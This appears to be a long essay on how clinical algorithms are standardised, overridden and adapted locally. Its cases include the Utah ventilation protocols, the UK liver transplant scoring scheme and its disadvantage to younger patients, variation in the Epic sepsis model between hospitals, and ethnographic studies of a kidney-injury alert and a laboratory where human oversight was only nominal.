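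If two doctors treat identical patients differently, one patient is getting worse care unless the treatments are equally good. A binding algorithm would give both patients the same treatment, but it would not by itself establish which treatment was better. If its designers chose the worse one, every patient would get it.

The best worked example of standardising bedside decisions comes from Alan Morris, an intensive-care doctor at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. In the 1980s his team was planning a trial to compare ordinary ventilation with a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body. The patients would have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. If every doctor adjusted the ventilator in their own way, nobody could tell whether the machine or the doctors had caused any difference in outcomes. The team therefore wrote ventilation rules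 detailed enough that any two clinicians with the same measurements would receive the same instruction, and ran the rules on a computer.

Each cycle typically starts with a blood test. The program takes the oxygen level and the current ventilator settings, applies a chain of if-then rules and produces a specific instruction, such as lowering the oxygen supply by a set amount and repeating the test after a set time. An ordinary guideline might read only "maintain adequate oxygen", leaving each doctor to decide what is adequate and how to achieve it. The clinician at the bedside accepts or declines the program's instruction. If she declines, the system records her reason, and the team reviews the refusals and rewrites the rules where the reasons are good. Morris and his colleagues later used the same approach for insulin.

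They reported that staff followed more than 90% of the instructions, but for some types of medication alert, staff override more than 90%. The design probably explains much of the difference, because the Utah instructions used the patient's latest measurements and clinicians had repeatedly corrected the rules that annoyed them. A hospital that installed someone else's protocol without that work might see much lower acceptance.

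Consistency also helped patients less than its supporters might have hoped. In 1999, Thomas East and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the ventilation protocols in 200 patients at several American hospitals. Patients on the protocol had less lung damage from over-inflation, but there was no clear difference in survival.

Morris's staff could always refuse his protocols' instructions, though people often cite those protocols when they argue for taking decisions away from individual doctors. The protocols made care nearly uniform by giving staff a very good default. Making the instructions binding could have removed only the last few per cent of variation, and the rules were wrong in some of the cases where staff refused. The team would also have lost the recorded reasons for refusals, which it used to improve the rules.

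### When an exception costs another patient

The Utah argument changes when treatment is scarce. When the BBC published *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, about 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year. If a surgeon in Leeds could move her own patient up the list, someone in Birmingham or London would lose the liver, and nobody in the room would speak for that person. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a letter from surgeons and liver specialists, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) described any adjustment as "simply a case of causing harm to one to help another".

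A transplant surgeon's duty to her own patient is normally a good thing, but it makes her a poor judge of whether that patient or someone else's should get a liver. If every surgeon could make exceptions, livers would tend to go to the patients whose doctors argued hardest. This is a reason for a binding rule even if every surgeon is excellent at predicting survival, so it does not depend on the research on formulas.

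The UK has had such a rule since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that the scheme replaced regional matching with a single national list for adults, to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths among people waiting. The organisation's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), requires every transplant centre to use the same criteria "in the interests of equity and justice".

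When a liver becomes available from an adult whose brain has died, the most urgent cases come first, followed by several smaller groups, such as patients who need a heart or lung as well. Most of the remaining livers go through the Transplant Benefit Score. The program first makes a random draw, which gives a 10% chance that the liver will go to a separate list of patients with less typical conditions, ranked by waiting time. Otherwise it takes the patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor. For each one, it uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor to calculate

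score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

If the model predicts that a patient will live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it, the patient scores 1,300. A patient predicted to live 1,600 days with it and 900 without it scores 700, so the first patient gets the offer, subject to rules about blood groups. The program calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any tie by registration number, leaving no part of the order for a person to decide.

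### What surgeons can still decide

The surgeon can still override the algorithm by refusing an offer, which lets someone else have the liver. She has 45 minutes to respond, and she may decide that this liver is too risky for her patient and that it is better to wait for another. If she accepts, the centre may use the liver only for the patient named in the offer, so she can't give it to a patient lower on the list.

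For another large group of livers, the algorithm does not choose the patient. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the local transplant centre is offered the liver and may give it to any suitable patient on its own list. These livers carry roughly twice the risk of failure. Most centres choose the patient in greatest need, but they also weigh factors such as size, age and how long the liver will be without a blood supply. In Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), Richard Baker, who leads on patient safety at NHS Blood and Transplant, reports that such donors are now the majority across all organs, so the binding part of the scheme probably covers much less than the whole liver supply.

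NHS Blood and Transplant also suspended the rule between March and July 2020 because of the pandemic. During those months, centres could consider any of their patients for a liver that the algorithm had offered to a named patient, according to the organisation's monitoring report.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years of the scheme and that patients survived longer after joining the list, with no loss in survival after transplantation. Before 2018, the period used for comparison, the UK also had a regional system and a different way of choosing patients. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from binding surgeons to the score rather than from a national list or a better score.

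### The complaint from younger patients

Younger adults soon appeared to be doing badly. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60 before the new algorithm, and 156 days longer after it. A longer wait is not necessarily unfair, since a patient who can safely wait perhaps should. But AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes a stronger claim from the Financial Times, in which Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough, "no matter how ill" they were.

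In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled the score for patients of different ages. Their median results show where the gap comes from.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
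| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The second row is odd because a young adult with a new liver can hope to live for decades, yet the model predicts almost the same survival for her as for someone much older. It counts only the first five years after the transplant, or about 1,826 days. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) explains that the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, and that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. Since the predicted benefit is nearly equal, the ranking depends mostly on how soon the model expects each patient to die without a transplant, and it expects older patients to die much sooner.

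Attia and colleagues also compared the score with UKELD, a measure of how severe a patient's liver disease is, on which 49 is the usual minimum for a transplant. Some older patients could be likely to receive an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger ones needed more than 60. This supports Trivedi's complaint, though it falls short of his word "impossible". The American system and Eurotransplant, which shares organs between several European countries, did not favour older patients in this way.

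In the scheme's favour, the same study found that moving livers towards older patients made death rates more equal across age groups. Someone who wants every patient to have the same chance of surviving the wait could reasonably prefer that result. It is harder to defend given the scheme's own aim of gaining the most years of life, because the formula does not count any year after the fifth.

### Correcting a binding rule

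NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Its monitoring reports record that it updated the score's statistical estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, set to zero the weight for whether a patient was already in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant also reports that in September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients received named offers until the organisation removed it. A binding rule carries the risk of mistakes like these, and an error in the national score changes the order of the whole list, whereas a surgeon with a poor understanding of survival statistics affects only her own patients.

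The organisation then set up a wider review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report from September 2025, supports a recommendation to stop using age as an unadjusted factor. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. The draft also proposed a simpler score based on need, extra points for patients whose condition the score underrates, a calculator for patients and a way to appeal. By December 2025, according to Manas, the committee had finished and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead the changes. Rowe had co-written a letter in the Lancet criticising the algorithm, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023).

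PSC Support's most serious complaint is about delay. It cites the draft report's finding that changes were still not in place more than five years after NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers had agreed them. In the meantime, the livers that centres could allocate themselves had been "a lifeline" for some of the charity's members, because doctors could use them to help patients whom the score ranked too low. The charity wants to keep that discretion until the new system has been shown to work. Local judgment was making up for an unfair rule here, which is awkward for anyone who thinks fairness requires rules to bind everywhere. That judgment may also have helped the patients of some centres more than others.

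A binding rule can allow exceptions without leaving them to the treating doctor. In the United States, a transplant programme that thinks a patient's score understates the urgency can ask a national board for a higher one, according to *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* from OPTN, the network that runs organ allocation there. If the board refuses, the programme can appeal, according to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. The doctor supplies the facts about the patient, and people with less of a stake in that patient decide whether the facts justify moving the patient ahead of others. The board's review takes time, which a patient with hours to live may not have.

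When a whole group of patients has the same complaint about a rule, changing the rule makes more sense than overriding it for one of them. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that under UK rules, children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority from the following week. A surgeon's override could have helped only one child, at the expense of whichever patient happened to lose the heart.

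The case for binding is therefore strongest where a practitioner would be taking something scarce from a patient she isn't responsible for. That covers organs and, to some extent, intensive-care beds and places on an operating list. It barely applies to a sepsis alert, since a doctor who declines to give antibiotics isn't taking them from anyone else. Even for livers, the British policy is less rigid for the most urgent patients. A surgeon who wants to accept a liver for someone further down the most urgent list must first talk to the surgeons whose patients are ahead. Similarly, a hospital could require a surgeon to ring the colleague whose patient would lose a place before she gets a longer theatre slot than the planning program allows.

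## The case for adapting the algorithm to the hospital

People who hold the third view argue that if an algorithm is often wrong in one hospital, the hospital should correct it there instead of leaving each nurse or doctor to work around it one patient at a time. Two surgeons can settle by phone who gets the theatre slot that day, but the planning program may make the same mistake the next morning.

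Working around a poorly fitted algorithm has drawbacks even when every override is right. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for nearly everyone who has just had dialysis. An experienced nurse on the kidney ward learns to ignore those alerts, but a nurse covering from another ward doesn't know to. Overrides also do little about missed cases, which produce no alert to reject. Only someone who controls the software can lower the threshold to flag more of them.

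An adapted algorithm could still be advice, a soft stop or a hard stop, so supporters of this view can disagree about how much freedom practitioners should have. They mainly want corrections made in the algorithm's design, where a team can look at hundreds of cases together.

### Local and standard use

Marabelli and colleagues describe a choice between contextual use, in which an organisation keeps redesigning an algorithm for each setting, and standardised use, in which it runs the same algorithm everywhere. They consider redesign expensive but effective, and standardised use cheaper but risky. One of their examples is the algorithm that graded British students in 2020. It combined teachers' assessments with each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade because of results they had no control over. Students from poorer areas were twice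 as likely as those from richer areas to have their results lowered.

They would still keep some algorithms uniform, such as one that sets priorities for COVID vaccination by age and health conditions. They argue that it should apply in the same way to every region of a country, whatever the region's main ethnic group, because anything else would be unfair and discriminatory. The UK's liver scheme is similar, since it also ranks patients for something scarce. A sepsis alert makes a prediction, which can be accurate in one hospital and poor in the next. This suggests letting predictions vary by place while keeping priorities the same. The two are not always separable, though, because the liver scheme's order of priority depends on predictions of survival.

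The sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg studied a cancer treatment protocol and the protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the emergency routine for a patient whose heart has stopped. In *Standardization in Action* (1997), they concluded more broadly that universality is always "local universality". A standard has to change how people work, but it also has to build on the work they already do, and those people change the standard in the process. For example, a NEWS2 score of 7 does little for the patient until the hospital has arranged who will come.

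Two case studies can show how staff make a standard work, but not whether different thresholds would be better for patients. The Royal College of Physicians could accept everything Timmermans and Berg wrote and still insist that no one change NEWS2's thresholds. The case for changing them needs evidence that the same thresholds perform differently in different hospitals.

### One alert in two hospitals

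Suppose an alert catches 80% of cases of an illness and correctly clears 90% of patients without it. Suppose also that prevalence, the share of patients who have the illness, is 10% in a city hospital and 2% in a rural one.

Among 1,000 patients at the city hospital, 100 are cases. The alert correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 patients, so nearly half its alarms are right. Among 1,000 patients at the rural hospital, 20 are cases. The alert correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so only about one alarm in seven is right, even though the alert is equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones at both hospitals.

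Either hospital could move the threshold. For example, a lower threshold might catch 90% of cases and clear 80% of the other patients, while a higher one might catch 60% and clear 97%.

| Threshold | City: cases caught (of 100) | City: false alarms | Rural: cases caught (of 20) | Rural: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 180 | 18 | 196 |
| Original | 80 | 90 | 16 | 98 |
| Higher | 60 | 27 | 12 | 29 |

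Lowering the threshold in the city hospital catches 10 more cases but adds 90 false alarms, or 9 for each extra case. In the rural hospital, it catches 2 more cases but adds 98 false alarms, or 49 for each extra case. Raising the threshold avoids only about 3 false alarms for each additional missed case in the city hospital, compared with about 17 in the rural hospital.

If both hospitals would accept up to 10 false alarms to catch one more case, the city hospital should lower its threshold and the rural hospital should raise it. Any single national threshold would be wrong for at least one of them, even though they accept the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

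The gap between 10% and 2% is realistic, and it can exist inside one hospital. In the study by Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, 10.0% of patients admitted through the emergency department had sepsis, compared with 2.2% of those admitted after a planned operation. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all visits, most of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. For patients admitted through that department, it was 18, which would still have flagged 36% of them. It may therefore be better to adapt the algorithm to a ward or a type of admission than to a whole hospital.

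### The Epic sepsis model across hospitals

The arithmetic assumes that an alert catches the same share of cases everywhere, but studies of the Epic Sepsis Model show that this is often untrue. Most of these studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

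*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Some of the gap therefore came from the difference in definitions.

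Two years later, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one American network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is probably harder to distinguish when patients have other conditions that cause abnormal readings. A new threshold can't solve that, because the model is worse at ranking those patients by their risk of sepsis.

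*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of version 1, including the one by Lyons and colleagues, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences instead of chance. Those differences could still be small, because the studies covered 922,754 cases in total, and in samples that large even small differences are very unlikely to be chance. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions did better, with an average of 0.70. That was close to the 0.73 Epic had reported, so a model built elsewhere can perform nearly as well as its developer reported.

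Comparing separate studies can also exaggerate how much hospitals differ. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of version 1 with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Dutta and colleagues explain that the 0.47 came from researchers who counted only the scores given before treatment began, and who got 0.62 when they counted all the scores. The 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes.

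Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of version 2 is a fairer comparison because it used one definition of sepsis at all four health systems. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
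| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients without sepsis correctly cleared | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that mainly serves poorer patients, had the best AUROC and cleared the most patients correctly. But a larger share of its alarms were false than Oregon's, because so few of its patients had sepsis. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, and the model was weakest there. The researchers think the model is better at finding infections patients already have when they arrive than infections that start during a complicated stay.

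The model's usefulness also depended on how quickly a hospital could do a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis within that hour and before they had a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Michigan might help those patients more by speeding up its blood tests than by changing the model, so it sometimes makes sense to adapt the hospital to the algorithm.

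These results are much better evidence that performance varies than that local tuning fixes it. The AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after all four health systems had tuned the model. Version 2 beat version 1 everywhere, but Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed faults in the original. The researchers say they cannot judge how the model would have performed without tuning, and they did not measure whether patients did better.

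Even on one set of patients, a model's measured performance depends heavily on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested their locally trained model against three common definitions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, a spread almost as wide as the difference between the four health systems. A hospital that compares its own result with a published one needs to check the definition first.

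Some algorithms may need less adapting than others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services within a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements studied had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Scores with fixed rules became less accurate in services where the measurements they use mattered less, while machine-learning models lost less accuracy. A service with few sepsis cases will produce fewer significant links anyway, so the 38% may exaggerate the difference. Still, the finding weakens the case for using a fixed score like NEWS2 in every service.

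Sepsis Watch, the tool that some Duke nurses were afraid to act on, is a good counter-example. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of it on about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, reports that the tool performed strongly across different health systems but that such results remain uncommon.

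### When the whole rule fits badly

Sometimes the problem is what the algorithm recommends. Watson for Oncology was an IBM product that suggested cancer treatments. IBM publicised agreement of up to 96% between its lung cancer suggestions and those of a panel of specialists, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). These results did not carry over from one hospital to another, partly because treatment guidelines, insurance payments and patients differed. If local insurance won't pay for the recommended drug, no threshold will make the recommendation useful. Measured agreement was also substantially higher when researchers accepted treatments that the software had listed only "for consideration".

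*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) traces some of these problems to who controls the design. When the people in control work far from the point of care, the tool often misses details of clinical work. For instance, managers may choose to predict long-term costs when staff need to know who needs help today. But a hospital's head office can be nearly as remote from the ward as a vendor, so moving control to the hospital doesn't guarantee nurses a say.

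A hospital can also write its own rule. At the University Hospital of Kigali, in Rwanda, two trainee doctors supervised by their professor wrote a flowchart for patients with HIV who had been coughing for more than three weeks. *Is increasing complexity of algorithms the price for higher accuracy?* (Mukabatsinda, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used records from 2002 to compare it with flowcharts from the WHO and the medical charity Médecins sans Frontières (MSF). The local flowchart would have correctly identified 95.7% of 184 diagnoses, MSF's 88% and the WHO's 70%.

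The WHO flowchart missed 22 of 25 cases of tuberculosis in the lining of the lungs and offered no way to tell two kinds of pneumonia apart. The local flowchart started with a chest X-ray, which the hospital could read on the first day, while MSF's started with tests of coughed-up mucus. Patients would have waited an average of 1.9 days for appropriate treatment under the local flowchart and 3.5 days under MSF's.

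The researchers had no independent way to know which diagnoses were right. They used the final diagnoses of the hospital's own doctors, which often lacked laboratory proof, and those doctors had trained the people who wrote the local flowchart. The 95.7% may therefore partly measure how well the trainees agreed with their teachers. The local flowchart was also the most detailed of the three, and Mukabatsinda and colleagues attribute its accuracy to that detail. A flowchart from Geneva with the same amount of detail might have done as well. Nobody at the hospital had used any of the three in daily practice.

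### Testing the algorithm again and again

If performance varies this much, a good result elsewhere is fairly weak evidence that a model will work at a particular hospital. External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its designers built it. In a 2023 article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argue that each hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it, and keep repeating the test for as long as the model stays in use.

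Mass General Brigham's work shows what a first round can involve. The network trained the model on its own patients, then ran it silently for five and a half months. Researchers read 35 patients' records to confirm that their computer searches identified sepsis correctly. They then calculated how many cases the model would have missed, and how many false alarms it would have given, at each threshold. A hospital can use those figures to choose a threshold or decide not to switch the alert on.

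Repeating the test matters because an algorithm's performance can drift as patients, equipment or practice change. Reinmund and colleagues mention a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, which looks for heart damage, while introducing a model to warn that patients were deteriorating. The new results no longer matched the scale the model required. An outside test of the model could not have revealed the mismatch, because the change happened in that hospital's own laboratory.

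Later rounds are harder than the first because the alert already affects what staff do. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 arrived. They could not test both versions with the alerts hidden from staff, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

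Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without even a first round of internal testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the 2021 researchers' complaint about "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", which may not reflect how a model performs in practice. Recurring local validation would at least give a hospital its own figures. But the case for it rests on evidence that performance varies, not on a trial showing that continued testing improves patients' health.

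### Cost, small hospitals and bad habits

Testing and redesign cost money, and the time saved may not cover it. In the rural hospital in the earlier example, the higher threshold avoids about 69 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If each takes a nurse five minutes, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year saves about 290 hours, far less than the working year of the analyst it might have to hire. The case for spending the money therefore depends mainly on how many more cases a better threshold would catch and how much harm it would prevent by sparing people who are not ill from treatment. A hospital can also make inexpensive changes without rebuilding the model, such as changing a threshold once somebody has the figures, or silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that the silencing would substantially cut the number of alerts, although it would not make the remaining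 ones more accurate.

Small hospitals have too few cases, a problem that money alone can't solve. The study by Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, an American category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If a model caught 80% of those, the true share could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. For one hospital with half as many cases, the range would be about 69% to 91%, which is too wide to tell a good threshold from a mediocre one.

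The usual solution is to pool data, as those two hospitals did through their nine-hospital network. But they accounted for only about 6% of the visits in the study, so a model trained on the whole network mostly reflects patients in larger hospitals. The two hospitals' sepsis rate was 0.9%, compared with 3.9% in the network's academic hospitals. Small hospitals in different networks might do better pooling data with one another, if they use the same software. Otherwise, a small hospital may be safer with a well-tested standard algorithm than with a local one that nobody has enough cases to check.

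A shared rule also makes hospitals comparable. A NEWS2 score of 7 means the same thing on the ward sending a patient and at the hospital receiving her, and a nurse who changes jobs doesn't have to relearn it. These benefits would disappear if every hospital altered the scoring, which is a good reason to leave NEWS2 alone, but this reason applies less to an alert that only one hospital's staff will see. Hospitals can also be compared without identical thresholds, as Wong and colleagues did when they used a different one at each health system. A national body could set how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra case detected and let each hospital work out its own threshold.

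The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a hospital may build its own mistakes into the algorithm. If doctors at a hospital often overlook sepsis in confused elderly patients, its records will count many of those patients as free of sepsis, and a model trained on those records will tend to give similar patients low scores. Local validation against the same records would not reveal the problem and would suggest that the model works. The British grading algorithm illustrates the same risk. It hurt students in poorer areas because it used local data, their own schools' past results, although Marabelli and colleagues present it as a standard rule applied too widely.

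Supporters of adaptation can reply that a hospital should judge its algorithm against an outside standard. Doctors from elsewhere could review a sample of records, including those of patients whom nobody treated for sepsis. Writing local practice down can also expose its faults. In a comparison involving only three patients in Kigali, doctors took nearly seven days to treat empyema (pus around the lung), but their trainees' flowchart would have led to treatment in under two. Outside review would probably catch the worst mistakes, but it would bring back some of the central control and cost that local adaptation was supposed to avoid.

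### Where the three views disagree about facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much fairness between patients matters when livers are scarce. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

The case for adapting an algorithm depends partly on how badly central rules fit individual hospitals. If a vendor's model or a national score works about equally well in most places, adapting it wastes money. The sepsis studies suggest that the fit can vary a lot, and one order-entry system did badly in one hospital and well in another. But an alert's performance also depends on the work staff do to make it usable, so a bad result does not always mean the algorithm is at fault.

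The case for adapting the algorithm also depends on whether practitioners' overrides help. If they usually improve on the algorithm's output, a hospital can tolerate an algorithm that fits imperfectly. If practitioners mostly override correct outputs, the hospital has more reason to improve the design and to limit overrides more tightly.

The first view also works only if practitioners can use their permission to override in practice. The more often fear or delay stops them, the more important it is to get the algorithm right beforehand.

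Finally, the views differ on who can detect a failing algorithm. A nurse may notice that one alert makes no sense, but she can't calculate how many cases the algorithm misses. Her hospital can, if it has enough cases and the staff to count them. A national body has far more cases, but it may not know that one hospital has changed a blood test.

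## What fieldwork shows about algorithms in local settings

Counting missed cases can show that an algorithm performs badly in a particular hospital, but it doesn't explain what staff do about it or why the problem continues. To find that out, researchers use ethnography, which involves watching people at work and interviewing them, often over months or years.

Marabelli, Newell and Page studied a healthcare network in the United States and summarised their early results in 2018 in *Algorithmic Decision-making in the US Healthcare Industry*. They suggest that national-level algorithms may harm the quality of care by ignoring social and cultural differences between places. In their view, hospital-level algorithms help practitioners balance national best practice against the needs of unusual patients, because practitioners can override these algorithms. They conclude that responsible use of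 algorithms requires constant supervision.

The published evidence for these conclusions is thin, so the study is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as support for them. The 2018 abstract describes research in progress and says the team needs more data. It names no algorithm, describes no particular override and gives no figures on patients. A conference abstract under the same title, *Algorithmic Decision-making in the US Healthcare Industry* (2019), no longer calls the findings preliminary, but it still says only that national algorithms "might be detrimental".

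It also treats who designs an algorithm and who can override it as the same question. NEWS2 is a national score, but a worried nurse may always do more than it requires. A hospital can also write its own rule and enforce it with a hard stop. A much fuller study of a national alert in two English hospitals helps separate the two questions.

### One kidney alert in two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is sudden and potentially fatal damage to the kidneys. By one estimate it affects up to 15% of people admitted to hospital in England, on almost any kind of ward, and staff who are not kidney specialists often know little about it. Since 2015, every acute hospital in England has had to use an algorithm to detect it. *Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020), based on a three-year ethnography, examines how the algorithm was used in two hospitals, called X and Y.

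The algorithm uses creatinine, a by-product of muscle activity that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A level of 150 might be normal for someone with long-standing kidney disease, but it would be a sudden doubling for someone whose level was 75 last month. The algorithm therefore compares each new result with an earlier one, the baseline, and grades any sharp rise on a scale from stage 1 to stage 3. National guidance divides what follows the blood test into three phases. The laboratory's software detects a possible kidney injury, someone or something alerts the clinicians, and the clinicians respond.

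The guidance left each hospital to organise the alert and the response. Hospital X had an advanced electronic record system and its own department for improving care. It connected the algorithm directly to the patient record, which prompted staff to confirm the diagnosis and then work through a list of actions, such as testing the patient's urine, stopping certain blood pressure drugs and repeating the blood test. Hospital Y had no such system, so it hired two specialist nurses. They checked every alert by hand, told the ward about the real cases, started a paper checklist and returned to check on the patient.

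Both hospitals had to deal with three weaknesses in the algorithm.

| Problem | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Ward staff reject it when the record system asks them to confirm | A specialist nurse rejects it before telling the ward |
| Missed case | Ward staff have to notice it themselves | The hospital accepts more false alarms in order to miss no cases |
| No baseline | Ward staff have to notice the gap and search for an earlier result | A specialist nurse helps the ward decide whether to search |

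False alarms caused the least trouble. The prompt at Hospital X was a soft stop, and anyone who could read the blood results could answer it. Staff could therefore easily override this national algorithm, although the American study might suggest otherwise.

Missed cases were much harder for Hospital X. Its assessment unit expected about 40 possible cases a day among roughly 200 blood tests. The person who ordered a test was often not the person who took the blood, and a third person might read the result. If the algorithm raised no alert, someone had to know enough about both the patient and the disease to suspect a problem. To help, the hospital added kidney injury to the "safety huddle", a meeting each ward held twice a day at shift changes. Some huddles worked well, but in others staff discussed kidney injury and nobody acted on it soon afterwards. Wards also struggled to find someone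 with the time and knowledge to lead a meeting that had to cover sepsis and falls as well.

The deadlines made this problem harder to see. Staff at Hospital X had 24 hours from the first alert to test the patient's urine and 12 hours to discuss the case with a specialist. Managers could check these times because the software recorded when each alert occurred. Missed cases had no alert and therefore no deadline, so the hospital could have met all its targets while some patients went untreated.

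When a patient had no baseline, staff had to look for one in the records of other hospitals or clinics, which could take a long time. Hospital Y, unlike Hospital X, had specialist nurses who could judge whether the search was worthwhile. If a patient looked seriously ill, the nurses could also help the ward call for urgent treatment without waiting for the baseline.

Bailey and colleagues use the term algorithmic work for what people do mainly to keep an algorithm functioning, such as confirming its alerts or finding a baseline, and distinguish it from care work, which people do for the patient. The same nurse often has to do both, so looking for an old blood result takes her away from the bedside. They call Hospital X's arrangement "dismembered" because one program passed possible cases to another and people became involved only afterwards. They compare Hospital Y's nurses with emergency-call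 staff who, in studies by Turnbull, Pope and colleagues, use software and manage the risks of automating a complicated and unpredictable task.

Hospital Y's solution had drawbacks too. If it also had 40 alerts a day and each took ten minutes to check, that would take nearly seven hours. Two nurses cannot cover every night and weekend, so some alerts would presumably wait. The claim that Hospital Y missed no cases also needs caution, because Bailey and colleagues give no count and are inconsistent about which algorithm the hospital used. They write in their methods section that both hospitals adopted the national one, but in their findings that Hospital Y developed its own. A more sensitive algorithm would miss fewer patients, but it still could not detect a rise in creatinine without an earlier result for comparison.

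Even so, the study gives good reason to think that a hospital can adapt an algorithm by changing the work around it. Hospital Y's most important change was to make named people responsible for the output, which it could have done without altering the formula.

### What ethnography can establish

Ethnography is useful for explaining how and why a rule fails. Bailey and colleagues followed a blood result from the laboratory to the ward and found the point at which nobody was responsible for it, which they could not have learned from a table of alert rates.

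A single case can also disprove a general assumption. *Redefining intelligence* (Van Voorst, 2025) describes an Estonian laboratory where software searched blood samples for patterns associated with rare diseases. Staff told Van Voorst that people supervised the software, but she never saw anyone question a result. They based new research and grant applications on its findings. When she asked one researcher whether someone should oversee the software, the researcher replied that she had no idea what the AI did, but that "it never makes mistakes". The staff seemed unaware that a pharmaceutical company had funded the programmer and asked for software that would detect diseases for which the company had treatments or was developing them.

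One laboratory is enough to show that an organisation can have formal human oversight but none in practice, though not how common this is. Van Voorst attended only one short meeting at which staff discussed the results, and she does not claim that the software made errors.

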